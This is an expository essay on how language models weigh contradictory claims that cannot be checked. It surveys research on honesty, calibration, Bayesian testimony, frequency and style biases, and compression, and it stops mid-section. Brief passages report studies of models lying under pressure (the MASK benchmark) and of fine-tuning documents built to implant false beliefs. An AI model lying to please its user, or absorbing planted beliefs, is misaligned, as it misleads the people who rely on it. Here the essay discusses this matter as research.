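# How language models choose between two contradictory claims that neither they nor the user can check

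## Judging a claim that cannot be checked

People sometimes give a language model two contradictory claims and ask which is true. A manager might paste in two employees' accounts of the same afternoon, or a reader might have found two websites that blame different people for the same fire. Often the model can recall the answer or look it up. A claim is *unverifiable* if the model cannot settle whether it is true from its training, the text it is given or any tool it has. If the model still favors one unverifiable account over the other, something other than knowledge of the fact must explain why. The reason may be real evidence, such as one employee's better record for accuracy, or an accident of presentation, such as which account the manager pasted first.

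### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and truthiness

*Truthfulness* is the tendency to assert what is true and avoid asserting what is false. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia has been truthful, regardless of the internal process that produced the answer. *Honesty* is the match between what a model asserts and what it believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a system that mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird. The system is honest, but its statement is false.

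*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes *calibration* as the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often things occur. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence each, about eighty should be right. Such a model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

*Truthiness* is the impression that a claim is true, produced by features that are not evidence for it. A report that a bridge is unsafe may seem truer next to a photograph of the bridge, even if the photograph shows nothing about its condition. The word was a rare variant of "truthfulness" until the American comedian Stephen Colbert gave it its present meaning in October 2005, in the first episode of his satirical programme *The Colbert Report*. Psychologists later borrowed it for experiments on what makes people believe a claim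 without evidence.

Some researchers use "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration and a model's knowledge of its own limits, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024). *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) separates what the world knows from what the model knows. Under this distinction, a model that admits it doesn't know a fact found in every encyclopedia is no more accurate, but it has described its own knowledge correctly. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that a false answer can come from ignorance or from dishonesty. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish between the two.

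Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a fact neutrally, asked again in a situation that rewarded a false statement, and counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted the neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Those models are old now, but the result still shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

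When a claim cannot be checked, honesty is easier to measure than truthfulness or calibration, because a test of honesty compares the model's outputs only with each other. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without working out what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that a system rewarded for a falsehood, and tested only for honesty, would have an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. The practical advantage of truthfulness disappears when the claim is unverifiable, because the evaluator has nothing to compare it with. Calibration cannot be measured either, because nobody can count the right answers.

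It does require a belief, though, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an open controversy over whether language models have any. Ren and colleagues avoid this controversy by using a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. If the answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record no belief. A model that reads two strangers' accounts of a meeting may well have no belief about which is true, in which case confidently choosing either account would misrepresent its state.

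One version of the truthfulness standard still applies to claims that cannot be checked. Evans and colleagues would hold systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A flat assertion with a 50% chance of being wrong could count as negligent even if nobody ever learns whether it was wrong.

### Five kinds of unverifiable claim

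A claim can be easy for people to check and still lie outside what a particular model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which anyone with a map can see is false. The most common unverifiable claims are probably of this kind, about facts that other people know but that are missing from the model's training and prompt, such as the opening hours of a village library. A model with a search tool can check many of them.

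Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad formalize the idea, using K for whatever a model has retained from training. A claim is true for that model if its probability given K reaches some threshold, and false if the probability of its negation does. If both fall short, the claim is "neither". This label does not indicate whether the claim is actually true. It covers claims the model has no information about as well as contested claims, about which it may have plenty.

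Statements about things that do not exist are a second source of trouble. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up statements such as that the city of Staakess is in the country of Marbate, and that the drug Alostat treats the disease candigemia. They labeled both these statements and their denials "neither". A logician might object that the denial is true, since a city that does not exist is not in Marbate. In practice, an invented town can look just like an obscure one to a model, so the model may be unable to distinguish a fact it lacks from one that does not exist.

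Some claims concern private events. For example, two people were alone in a room, and one says that the other promised to repay a loan. Either the promise was made or it wasn't, but no search will find the answer. Only the two people can attest to what happened, so the model has to rely on their accounts and its general sense of how such conversations go.

Open scientific questions and claims about future events may be settled later, by research or by the passage of time. Forecasts are unusually useful to researchers, who can record a model's confidence now and score its calibration once the outcome is known. Models also have more material on open scientific questions than on private events, and may have been trained on hundreds of papers on each side. Jones and Bergen caution that the accepted truth of many claims has changed over time, so any researcher's answer key is provisional. Evans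 and colleagues worry that rules for truthful AI could entrench current opinion, so they would let systems propose unconventional theories.

The last category is disputes about values, such as whether it is worse to break a promise or to hurt a friend. Philosophers disagree about whether answers to such questions can be true. If they can't, no evidence could settle the matter, and it makes little sense to ask for the probability that one side is right. Ren and colleagues left subjective and widely debated questions out of their benchmark.

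These differences affect how far an experiment's results generalise. Researchers can imitate a missing fact fairly well by using a question with a known answer that the model has not learned, but they have no comparable substitute for a dispute about values. Some models can at least identify claims they cannot judge. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave no verdict on over 99 per cent of the statements chosen as non-verifiable, while correctly judging every true checkable statement and over 93 per cent of the false ones. But the task was to judge statements true or false, and a prompt that asks which of two rival accounts is right puts more pressure on the model to pick one.

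### How a model produces a choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, it computes a probability P(τ | x) for every token τ in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in human writing. The model learns from this which continuations are likely. Likely continuations are often true, because people write down many true things, but people also write down superstitions. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would produce common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

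In a later stage, people compare answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people preferred. Jones and Bergen describe this as training a model to elicit particular psychological reactions. Raters who know the right answer can reward it, but when a claim can't be verified, they can reward only other qualities, which might include admitting doubt or sounding confident. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but it can't check two witnesses' stories in the same way.

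To find out which of two claims a model favours, researchers can label the claims A and B, ask the model for a letter, and read off the probability of each, known as the *option probabilities*. If the model puts 0.54 on A and 0.36 on B, with the remainder on other tokens, then A has 60 per cent of the probability given to the two options. The method is quick and picks up small shifts. But 0.54 is the probability of writing a letter, and treating it as confidence in a claim requires further evidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that large models were well calibrated on a varied set of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration tended to improve with size. Calibration was worse on material unlike the models' training data, and the questions all had known answers. Anyone who reads option probabilities as degrees of belief in an unverifiable claim is assuming that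 the calibration carries over.

*Repeated sampling* means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. It works even when the developer keeps the model's probabilities private or the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The resulting percentages vary by chance. If a model chooses A in 60 of 100 samples, the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is about 5 percentage points.

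*Free text* comes closest to ordinary use, since the model can hedge, refuse or take neither side, but someone then has to classify the answer. Ren and colleagues used another language model for this, which treated "some people say" as no commitment and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a clear one. Its labels matched theirs on 86.4 per cent of the 150 examples they also labelled by hand.

These readings can differ for the same model. It could give A a probability of 60 per cent, choose A in nearly every sample after reasoning at length, and tell a user in free text that it cannot say. A bias in option probabilities is therefore a reason to check for the same bias in what users read, but is not enough to show that it exists there.

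### What two conflicting reports are worth

To call a preference a bias, we need a standard of sound judgement. The usual one comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose two witnesses disagree about whether a meeting ended at nine or at ten, and one of them is right. The witness who says nine is right about such things 80 per cent of the time, and the witness who says ten is right 60 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and nothing else favours either hour, so the prior probability of each is one half.

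If the meeting ended at nine, this pair of reports requires the more reliable witness to be right and the other to be wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it ended at ten, the more reliable witness must be wrong and the other right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The even priors cancel, and

P(nine | both reports) = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73.

The result is old. Siméon-Denis Poisson derived the general formula in 1837, in a work on the judgements of courts now available as *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019). If q is the prior probability of nine, and p and p′ are the reliabilities of the witnesses who say nine and ten, then

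P(nine | both reports) = q p (1 − p′) / [q p (1 − p′) + (1 − q)(1 − p) p′].

When p and p′ are equal, the probability returns to q, its value before either witness spoke. Poisson wrote that "two contrary testimonies of the same weight nullify each other". Antoine Augustin Cournot likewise concluded that if two of three witnesses have equal value and contradict each other, the third counts as though he had been alone (*English Translation of Cournot's "Exposition de la théorie des chances"*, 2019). In the example, an independent second witness for nine with a reliability of 0.6 would cancel the witness for ten and raise the probability to 0.8. A colleague who only repeats what the first witness told her would leave it at 0.73.

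Plausibility can therefore be legitimate evidence. Suppose both witnesses are equally reliable, but 90% of meetings in this office end by nine o'clock, so the prior for nine against ten is 0.9. Then the right answer is also 0.9, and a model is right to favour nine because of how such meetings usually go. A strong prior can even outweigh the better witness. With the original reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, ten is more likely than nine if the prior probability of nine is below about 0.27.

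The same reasoning applies to extraordinary claims. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), Pierre-Simon Laplace held that the less likely a reported fact is in itself, the more likely it is that the witness is mistaken or lying. If an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and a witness who is right 99 per cent of the time reports it, Poisson's formula for a single witness gives a probability of just under 1 per cent that it happened.

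The calculation is easier to follow in odds. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, a physicist's introduction to evidence in court, writes the rule as updated odds = Bayes factor × initial odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is, so evidence with a factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The witness for nine contributes a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the witness for ten contributes 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Their product gives odds of 8 to 3 in favour of nine, which is a probability of 0.73, as before.

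D'Agostini also works out what happens to evidence when it reaches the judge second-hand, which matters greatly for a language model because nearly everything in a prompt is somebody's report. In his example, drawing a white ball from a box favours one kind of box over another by a factor of 13. If an assistant reports the colour instead, and misreports it one time in six, the factor drops to 3.8. However strong the underlying evidence, the report can never favour one box by more than the ratio of the chance of a correct report to the chance of a false one, in this case 5. When a user writes "the door log shows that everyone left at ten", the model should weigh the statement as a report of the log.

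Two assumptions in the meeting example may not hold in real disputes. The first is that nine and ten are the only possible times. If half past nine is just as likely beforehand, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to name either wrong time, the odds between nine and ten are still 8 to 3, but the probability of nine falls from 0.73 to 0.67, and the chance that both witnesses are wrong is about 8 per cent. The second assumption is that someone knows how reliable the witnesses are. Usually nobody does, and a model has to estimate this from whatever the text reveals about the speakers. Poisson noted that two people with different prior knowledge can properly draw different conclusions from the same testimony. The formula specifies how to combine prior probabilities and reliabilities, but leaves considerable room for disagreement about their values. It also does not settle whether a probability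 of 0.73 is high enough to justify naming an hour or whether it is better to withhold judgement.

### Experiments without an answer key

An experimenter can still show that a model chose badly, even if nobody knows when the meeting ended and reasonable people can hold different priors. The method is to change one feature that has no bearing on the truth, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's choice changes. Such a feature has a Bayes factor of 1, so the model's answer should stay the same whatever priors and reliabilities it starts from.

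A researcher can test whether the order of two conflicting claims affects a model's choice by showing it a few hundred such pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the model picks the first claim in 65 per cent of the prompts, the merits of the claims cannot explain the excess over 50 per cent, because every claim comes first exactly once. The excess must come from position. The researcher also needs to repeat prompts unchanged, because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its choice even when the order stays the same.

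If the model answers nine when the claims appear in one order and ten when they are swapped, at least one of its answers is false. The researcher can conclude this without knowing when the meeting ended, but cannot tell from the experiment which answer is false. A consistent answer does not show that the model judged well either. A model that always picked the earlier hour would give the same answer in both orders, but it would be right only as often as meetings end at the earlier hour.

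It is hard to find a feature that is really irrelevant. A model that discounts a misspelt account may be using weak evidence, since a careless writer might also be a careless observer. A job title may bear on what a witness was in a position to see. Even order could carry information if people tend to put the version they trust first, though the experimenter can rule this out by telling the model that a coin toss decided the order. Ren and colleagues faced a related problem when they designed prompts to tempt models into lying. They avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", because a model that changed its answer after reading those words might have reasonably revised its belief, and the results would have counted that as a lie.

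## How training on contradictory text creates preferences between claims

Suppose that seven web pages date the start of a village brass band to 1921 and three date it to 1912, and that a language model trains on all ten. For each page, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the year on that page. If it gives 1921 a probability of p and 1912 the rest, its average penalty is

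−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Nothing in the formula depends on when the band really began.

The simplest reason for a model to favour one claim over another is that the claim appeared more often in its training text. Frequency is often a decent guide to the truth, because people who write independently about an event are more likely to agree on the right year than on any particular wrong one. But training also counts pages that merely copied another, which add no independent evidence.

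Researchers have also proposed that a model might favour claims from the kind of author who is usually right, or claims in text that looks carefully written. Another proposal is that a model might learn truths more easily than errors, because truths follow rules, whereas errors are often haphazard.

### Imitated falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is highly likely given a model's training text, and contrasted it with errors that come from incomplete learning. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, an error that better learning would fix. It also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. A model that learned its training text better might repeat this claim more reliably, since people often write it.

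The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of them, against 94 per cent for a human participant. The scoring was lenient, since "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

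The wording of the questions might have caused the large models' errors, especially as Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results make imitation a more likely explanation than awkward wording, although Lin and colleagues accepted that they could not easily rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning.

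*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Jason Wei and colleagues that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. By January 2025, the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). *ConflictScore* (2026) reported a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, though that model could use retrieved documents.

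High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA should be treated with some caution. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent from patterns in the answers, without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that offers only two answers per question. *Judging by the cover* still found surface clues to the right answer in that version, and its cleaned dataset keeps only 476 of the 790 pairs.

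Still, modern models clearly do not just repeat what people commonly say. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested beliefs such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and found that models were less likely than people to accept them. The web contains both the myths and their refutations, so a model can learn both. An unverifiable claim usually has no refutation to learn. Imitation is therefore a greater worry when many people repeat a rumour that nobody has been able to investigate.

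### The kind of author a text suggests

Joshi and colleagues propose that language models group the people who wrote their training text into *personas*, clusters of people who write alike. Writers who tend to be right may share a formal style, for example, or agree on certain facts. On this account, a model infers a persona from the prompt and continues in the same manner, so its answer depends on who seems to be speaking as well as on how often each claim appeared in training. It can then distinguish truths from falsehoods to some extent, although nobody labelled them during training.

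Joshi and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) Alpaca, a small model from 2023, on TruthfulQA questions with true answers, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. Its truthfulness rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The TruthfulQA questions were factually unrelated to one another, so learning about blood types, for example, could not have taught the model about the climate.

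Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to answer "no", which could explain part of this result. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged this and tested the models on 83 misconceptions from a different collection. There, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error of about 11 points. Training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. The evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can learn a general habit of giving true ones.

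Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations that simulated authors wrote with four invented operators. Each operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one version of the training data, authors A and B were usually right about all four operators and C was usually wrong. In another, each author was right about only two, with little overlap. Four new authors then used three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the model predicted they would write with the fourth.

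In the version with consistently reliable authors, the model predicted that a new author who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth, and that one who had been wrong would be wrong again. In the other version, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. A model can therefore use an author's reliability on some subjects to predict their reliability on a new one, but only if reliable authors in its training data have something in common.

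Joshi and colleagues could read both the correct and the incorrect result from the model's internal activations before it answered. They took this to mean that the model computes both and then picks the one that fits the author. They did not show that large models work this way, and every equation in their experiment began with a label naming its author, whereas ordinary text identifies its author less clearly.

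When a claim cannot be checked, the persona account predicts that a model will favour the version that sounds like its more reliable sources. But Joshi and colleagues did not identify the features that define a truthful persona, and they warned that these features might be only superficially related to truth.

### Formality, spelling and agreement with the majority

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested some of these features in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One version might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on five texts for each version, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts. Because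 the people did not exist, the model could not have learned the answers beforehand, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to unverifiable claims.

The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9 per cent of comparisons with novels and 60.7 per cent of comparisons with social media posts. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3 per cent). It preferred correctly spelt text to misspelt text in 59.5 per cent of comparisons. The preferences varied widely by type of fact. For example, the model preferred newspapers to novels in 80.1 per cent of comparisons about birth dates but only 55 per cent of those about employers. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the statements.

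Li and colleagues suggest that a model favours formal text about people it has never encountered because it has learned which features of a text predict agreement with other texts. Facts in newspapers tend to match facts elsewhere in the training text, while facts in novels often don't, so the model learns to treat newspaper style as a sign that a statement will match too.

In one experiment, researchers attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added biographies that supported one group's version or the other's, and they varied how often each group was supported. The remaining people had no extra biographies. When the support was evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the groups. As the support tilted towards one group, the model increasingly favoured that group's claims about the remaining people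 too, because it had learned which group was supported more often and applied this to claims without extra support.

The same method also changed the preference for newspapers over novels. Giving both styles equal support during fine-tuning removed the preference, and supporting novels nine times as often as newspapers reversed it. Li and colleagues could not afford to repeat the experiment on a model's original training, so their explanation of how the preference first arose remains a hypothesis.

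Models could plausibly learn to use style to choose between contradictory claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train models on documents without information about their source, which leaves style as the main way to tell sources apart. The names in a document may matter less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents written to implant a false belief. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more credible ones made little difference, while replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the belief. The rewritten documents were often more generic as well, which may explain part of this effect.

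A track record is legitimate evidence as long as it is a record of being right. Li and colleagues' models learned a record of agreeing with the majority, which is useful only when the majority is usually right. Style is also easy to fake. Rewriting one employee's account as a newspaper report doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Are errors harder to compress?

The remaining explanation relies on the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best theory M of some data D is the one that minimises L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the theory plus the length of the data when encoded using the theory.

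The rules of arithmetic are short and generate every correct answer. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a model has to memorise them one at a time. This might lead the model to prefer correct answers even when its training text contains true and false answers equally often. But a false rule applied consistently could be just as short as the true one. If models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress, that preference should disappear when the false answers follow such a rule.

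Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition the errors were random, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

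Researchers usually measure preference in such experiments with *pair accuracy*, the percentage of problems on which a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This measure can be misleading. Suppose that on every problem, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten possible errors 0.05. Its pair accuracy is perfect because the correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, but the errors together are as likely as the correct answer. The model may have learned only that half the solutions are wrong, without being able to predict which error will appear.

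Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with every error that the program generating the corpus could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)].

A model that copies the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 0.5, because the corpus contains each problem once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The sum in the denominator is the same whether the model puts the other half of the probability on that wrong answer or spreads it over dozens of others. In the example above, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, so the apparent preference disappears.

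### What survived the stricter test

The results for the main corpus, averaged over four training runs, are as follows. All figures are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Share, one false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
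| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

An 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the correct answer when the alternatives were random errors. This is a real preference, but much smaller than the pair accuracy of 87.4 per cent suggests. A model of the same size assigned 59.4 per cent to the correct answer after training on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

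Small models put a lot of probability on answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, models trained only on correct solutions gave the correct answer a share of 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 99.7 per cent at 86 million.

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share was 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, below 50 largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among answers of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3 per cent. Small models also showed no preference for the original Wikipedia paragraphs when Krestnikov replaced names in them consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan".

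When two consistent systems competed, models readily preferred the more frequent one. When 60 per cent of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models rated the false answer higher in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent they did so in 90 per cent of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. Frequency had less effect when the errors were random. With four different random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters still gave the correct answer a share of 36.1 per cent, whereas copying the frequencies would have given it 20 per cent.

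Pair accuracy still describes something a user would notice. Given the right answer and a random mistake, a model will often rate the right answer as more likely simply because random mistakes differ from one another, so each one is rare in the training text. A mistake that many people make is more common there, so a model may be less likely to reject it than one person's slip, even if both are equally wrong.

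### Why compression remains unproven

An early version of Krestnikov's paper made stronger claims about compression. One experiment mixed several false rules and chose one at random for each problem, which should have made the errors harder to compress. Moving from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The extra rules had only divided the probability of false answers among more of them.

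A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule. For a multiplication a × b, the rule added one of L stored numbers, chosen by the remainder when |a| is divided by L. A rule with 64 stored numbers takes longer to describe than a rule with one, so if the preference for correct answers were based on compression, it should have grown with L. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent with one number and 51.3 per cent with 64. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on description length and now treats compression as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism.

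The rule with one stored number is also an exception to the main finding that consistency often protects a falsehood in these experiments. The rule is completely consistent, because it adds the same amount to the first multiplication every time. Yet the correct answer's share was above 50 per cent at every model size, and as high as 62.6 per cent in the smallest models. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, which may partly explain the result, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

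A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length. Each false answer was off by one of ten amounts, and a digit visible in the problem determined which one, so a model could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scored them against the same set of about 17 possible errors in each case. The correct answer's share fell from 54.5 to 56.8 per cent with random errors to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent with predictable ones. It stayed above 50 per cent when the amount depended on all the numbers in the problem in a way the models failed to learn.

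These models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular error in the corpus, so it would be too strong to say that they came to prefer the falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had about 65 per cent of the combined probability of those two answers. The remaining probability on false answers was spread over other errors. The models may also have given correct answers less probability in general, and the two conditions used different problems, so Krestnikov could not separate these explanations.

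These results come from a single-author preprint about models far smaller than commercial ones. Most of the tests on models with more than a billion parameters used only two training runs per condition, and Krestnikov makes no claims about deployed models. Mathematics is also a special case, because the correct answer follows from the problem. No rule determines which of two employees left a gate unlocked, so a true account need not be easier to compress than a false one. If a company repeats the same false account of an accident in hundreds of documents, these results give some reason to doubt that training would filter it out, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

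Later training may not remove such preferences either. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six families of models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models' ability to separate true from false statements about a range of facts usually changed only slightly, and it declined in one family, OLMo 3. They improved more on negated statements that they had represented correctly but answered wrongly. That fits Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning can change which of two stored answers a model gives. For an unverifiable claim, the model may have no correct answer stored for later training to bring out.

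## Plausibility and the assumption that speakers tell the truth

Two tenants explain a broken window to their landlord. Ella says Tom slammed it, and Tom says a pheasant flew into it. If the landlord asks a language model who is right, the model may favour Ella simply because people slam windows more often than pheasants hit them.

A claim is *plausible* to a model if it fits the expectations the model formed in training, before it was given any details of the case. *Evidential support* comes from the case itself. If the claim is "A pheasant flew into the window", the support might be feathers on the sill or a second witness. *Fluency* is how predictable the wording is to the model. The pheasant sentence is ordinary English about an unusual event, and a clumsy sentence can describe a common one. But people tend to describe familiar events in familiar phrases, so plausibility and fluency are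 hard to separate in an experiment.

### When is plausibility evidence?

Under Bayes' theorem, a model is right to give weight to plausibility if its expectations match how often such things happen. The argument for trusting them has three premises:

1. What is common in text is common in the world.
2. The present case is an ordinary member of the population that the text describes.
3. The speaker did not shape the story to fit expectations.

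If all of these hold and the two reports are otherwise equally good, the more plausible account is more likely to be true.

Text can give a wrong impression of how common events are, because people often write about the ones they find unusual. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 makes an emergency landing, and that half of those landings lead to an article, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary flights. A million flights would then produce five articles about emergency landings and about 100 about other flights. Emergency landings would make up nearly 5 per cent of the articles, almost 5,000 times their share of flights. A model could correct for this if its training text also included accident statistics, but article counts alone would mislead it.

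A model's expectations also depend on more than the frequencies in its training text. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models descriptions of 60 situations with no known outcome, such as a person taking an exam, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. The average sum was between 4 and 17 points too high for 14 models, and 5 and 8 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call an excess optimism, although it could equally come from overrating failure. Either way, the models' estimates depended on whether they were asked about success or failure. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant lowered the sum in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models.

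The assumption that the case is ordinary is also often doubtful. Landlords rarely consult anyone about a broken window when everybody agrees how it broke, and a newspaper may report a pheasant strike because such strikes are rare.

A report of a rare event can be easy to believe. Poisson's formula for a single witness can make such a report very probably false, but it assumes that a mistaken witness would always report that same event. Suppose instead that a newspaper that is right 99 per cent of the time reports that ticket 412 won a raffle with 1,000 tickets. The chance that 412 won and the newspaper printed it is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. If another ticket won and the newspaper got it wrong, it was equally likely to print any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance of a false report of 412 is 0.999 × 0.01 × 1/999 = 0.00001. The report is therefore 99 per cent likely to be right, even though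 ticket 412 had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning.

So a model needs to consider how often someone would report this particular event falsely, as well as how often it happens. Tom has a motive to lie, but a pheasant is an odd lie to choose. Suppose that slamming is nine times as likely as a pheasant strike before anyone speaks, and that one of the tenants is lying. If Tom slammed the window, he needed a false story, and he might pick a pheasant one time in twenty, since he could also blame the wind or an old crack. If a pheasant hit it, Ella needed a false story, and she might accuse Tom of slamming the window one time in two. The odds of slamming against a pheasant are then

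9 × 1/20 : 1 × 1/2 = 0.45 : 0.5,

which makes the pheasant slightly more likely, at 53 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and a cunning liar might mention a pheasant for this very reason. But the numbers show how much depends on whether the speakers could choose their stories. Although a model should still give Ella's account credit for describing a common kind of accident, it counts that fact twice if it also treats it as a sign of her sincerity.

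### Laboratory reports that contradict expected biology

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) gives a model a choice between a plausible answer and a better-supported one. In its invented cases, twelve laboratories share some experiments, but a copying accident may have flipped the results in any laboratory's records, so that every increase appears as a decrease and vice versa. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are flipped.

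Two laboratories that ran the same experiment must have seen the effect go in the same direction. If their records agree, the accident flipped both or neither, and if they disagree, it flipped exactly one. The variable x is 0 for a laboratory whose records are unchanged and 1 for a laboratory whose records were flipped. Agreement between laboratories A and B then means x_A ⊕ x_B = 0, and disagreement means x_A ⊕ x_B = 1. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ.

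Such constraints can contradict one another. If A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A and C disagree, no answer satisfies all three constraints, and the best answer is the one that satisfies the most. Each case in the experiment had 22 constraints from shared experiments and two from laboratories whose status the model knew. Exactly one answer satisfied 23 of the 24, another satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

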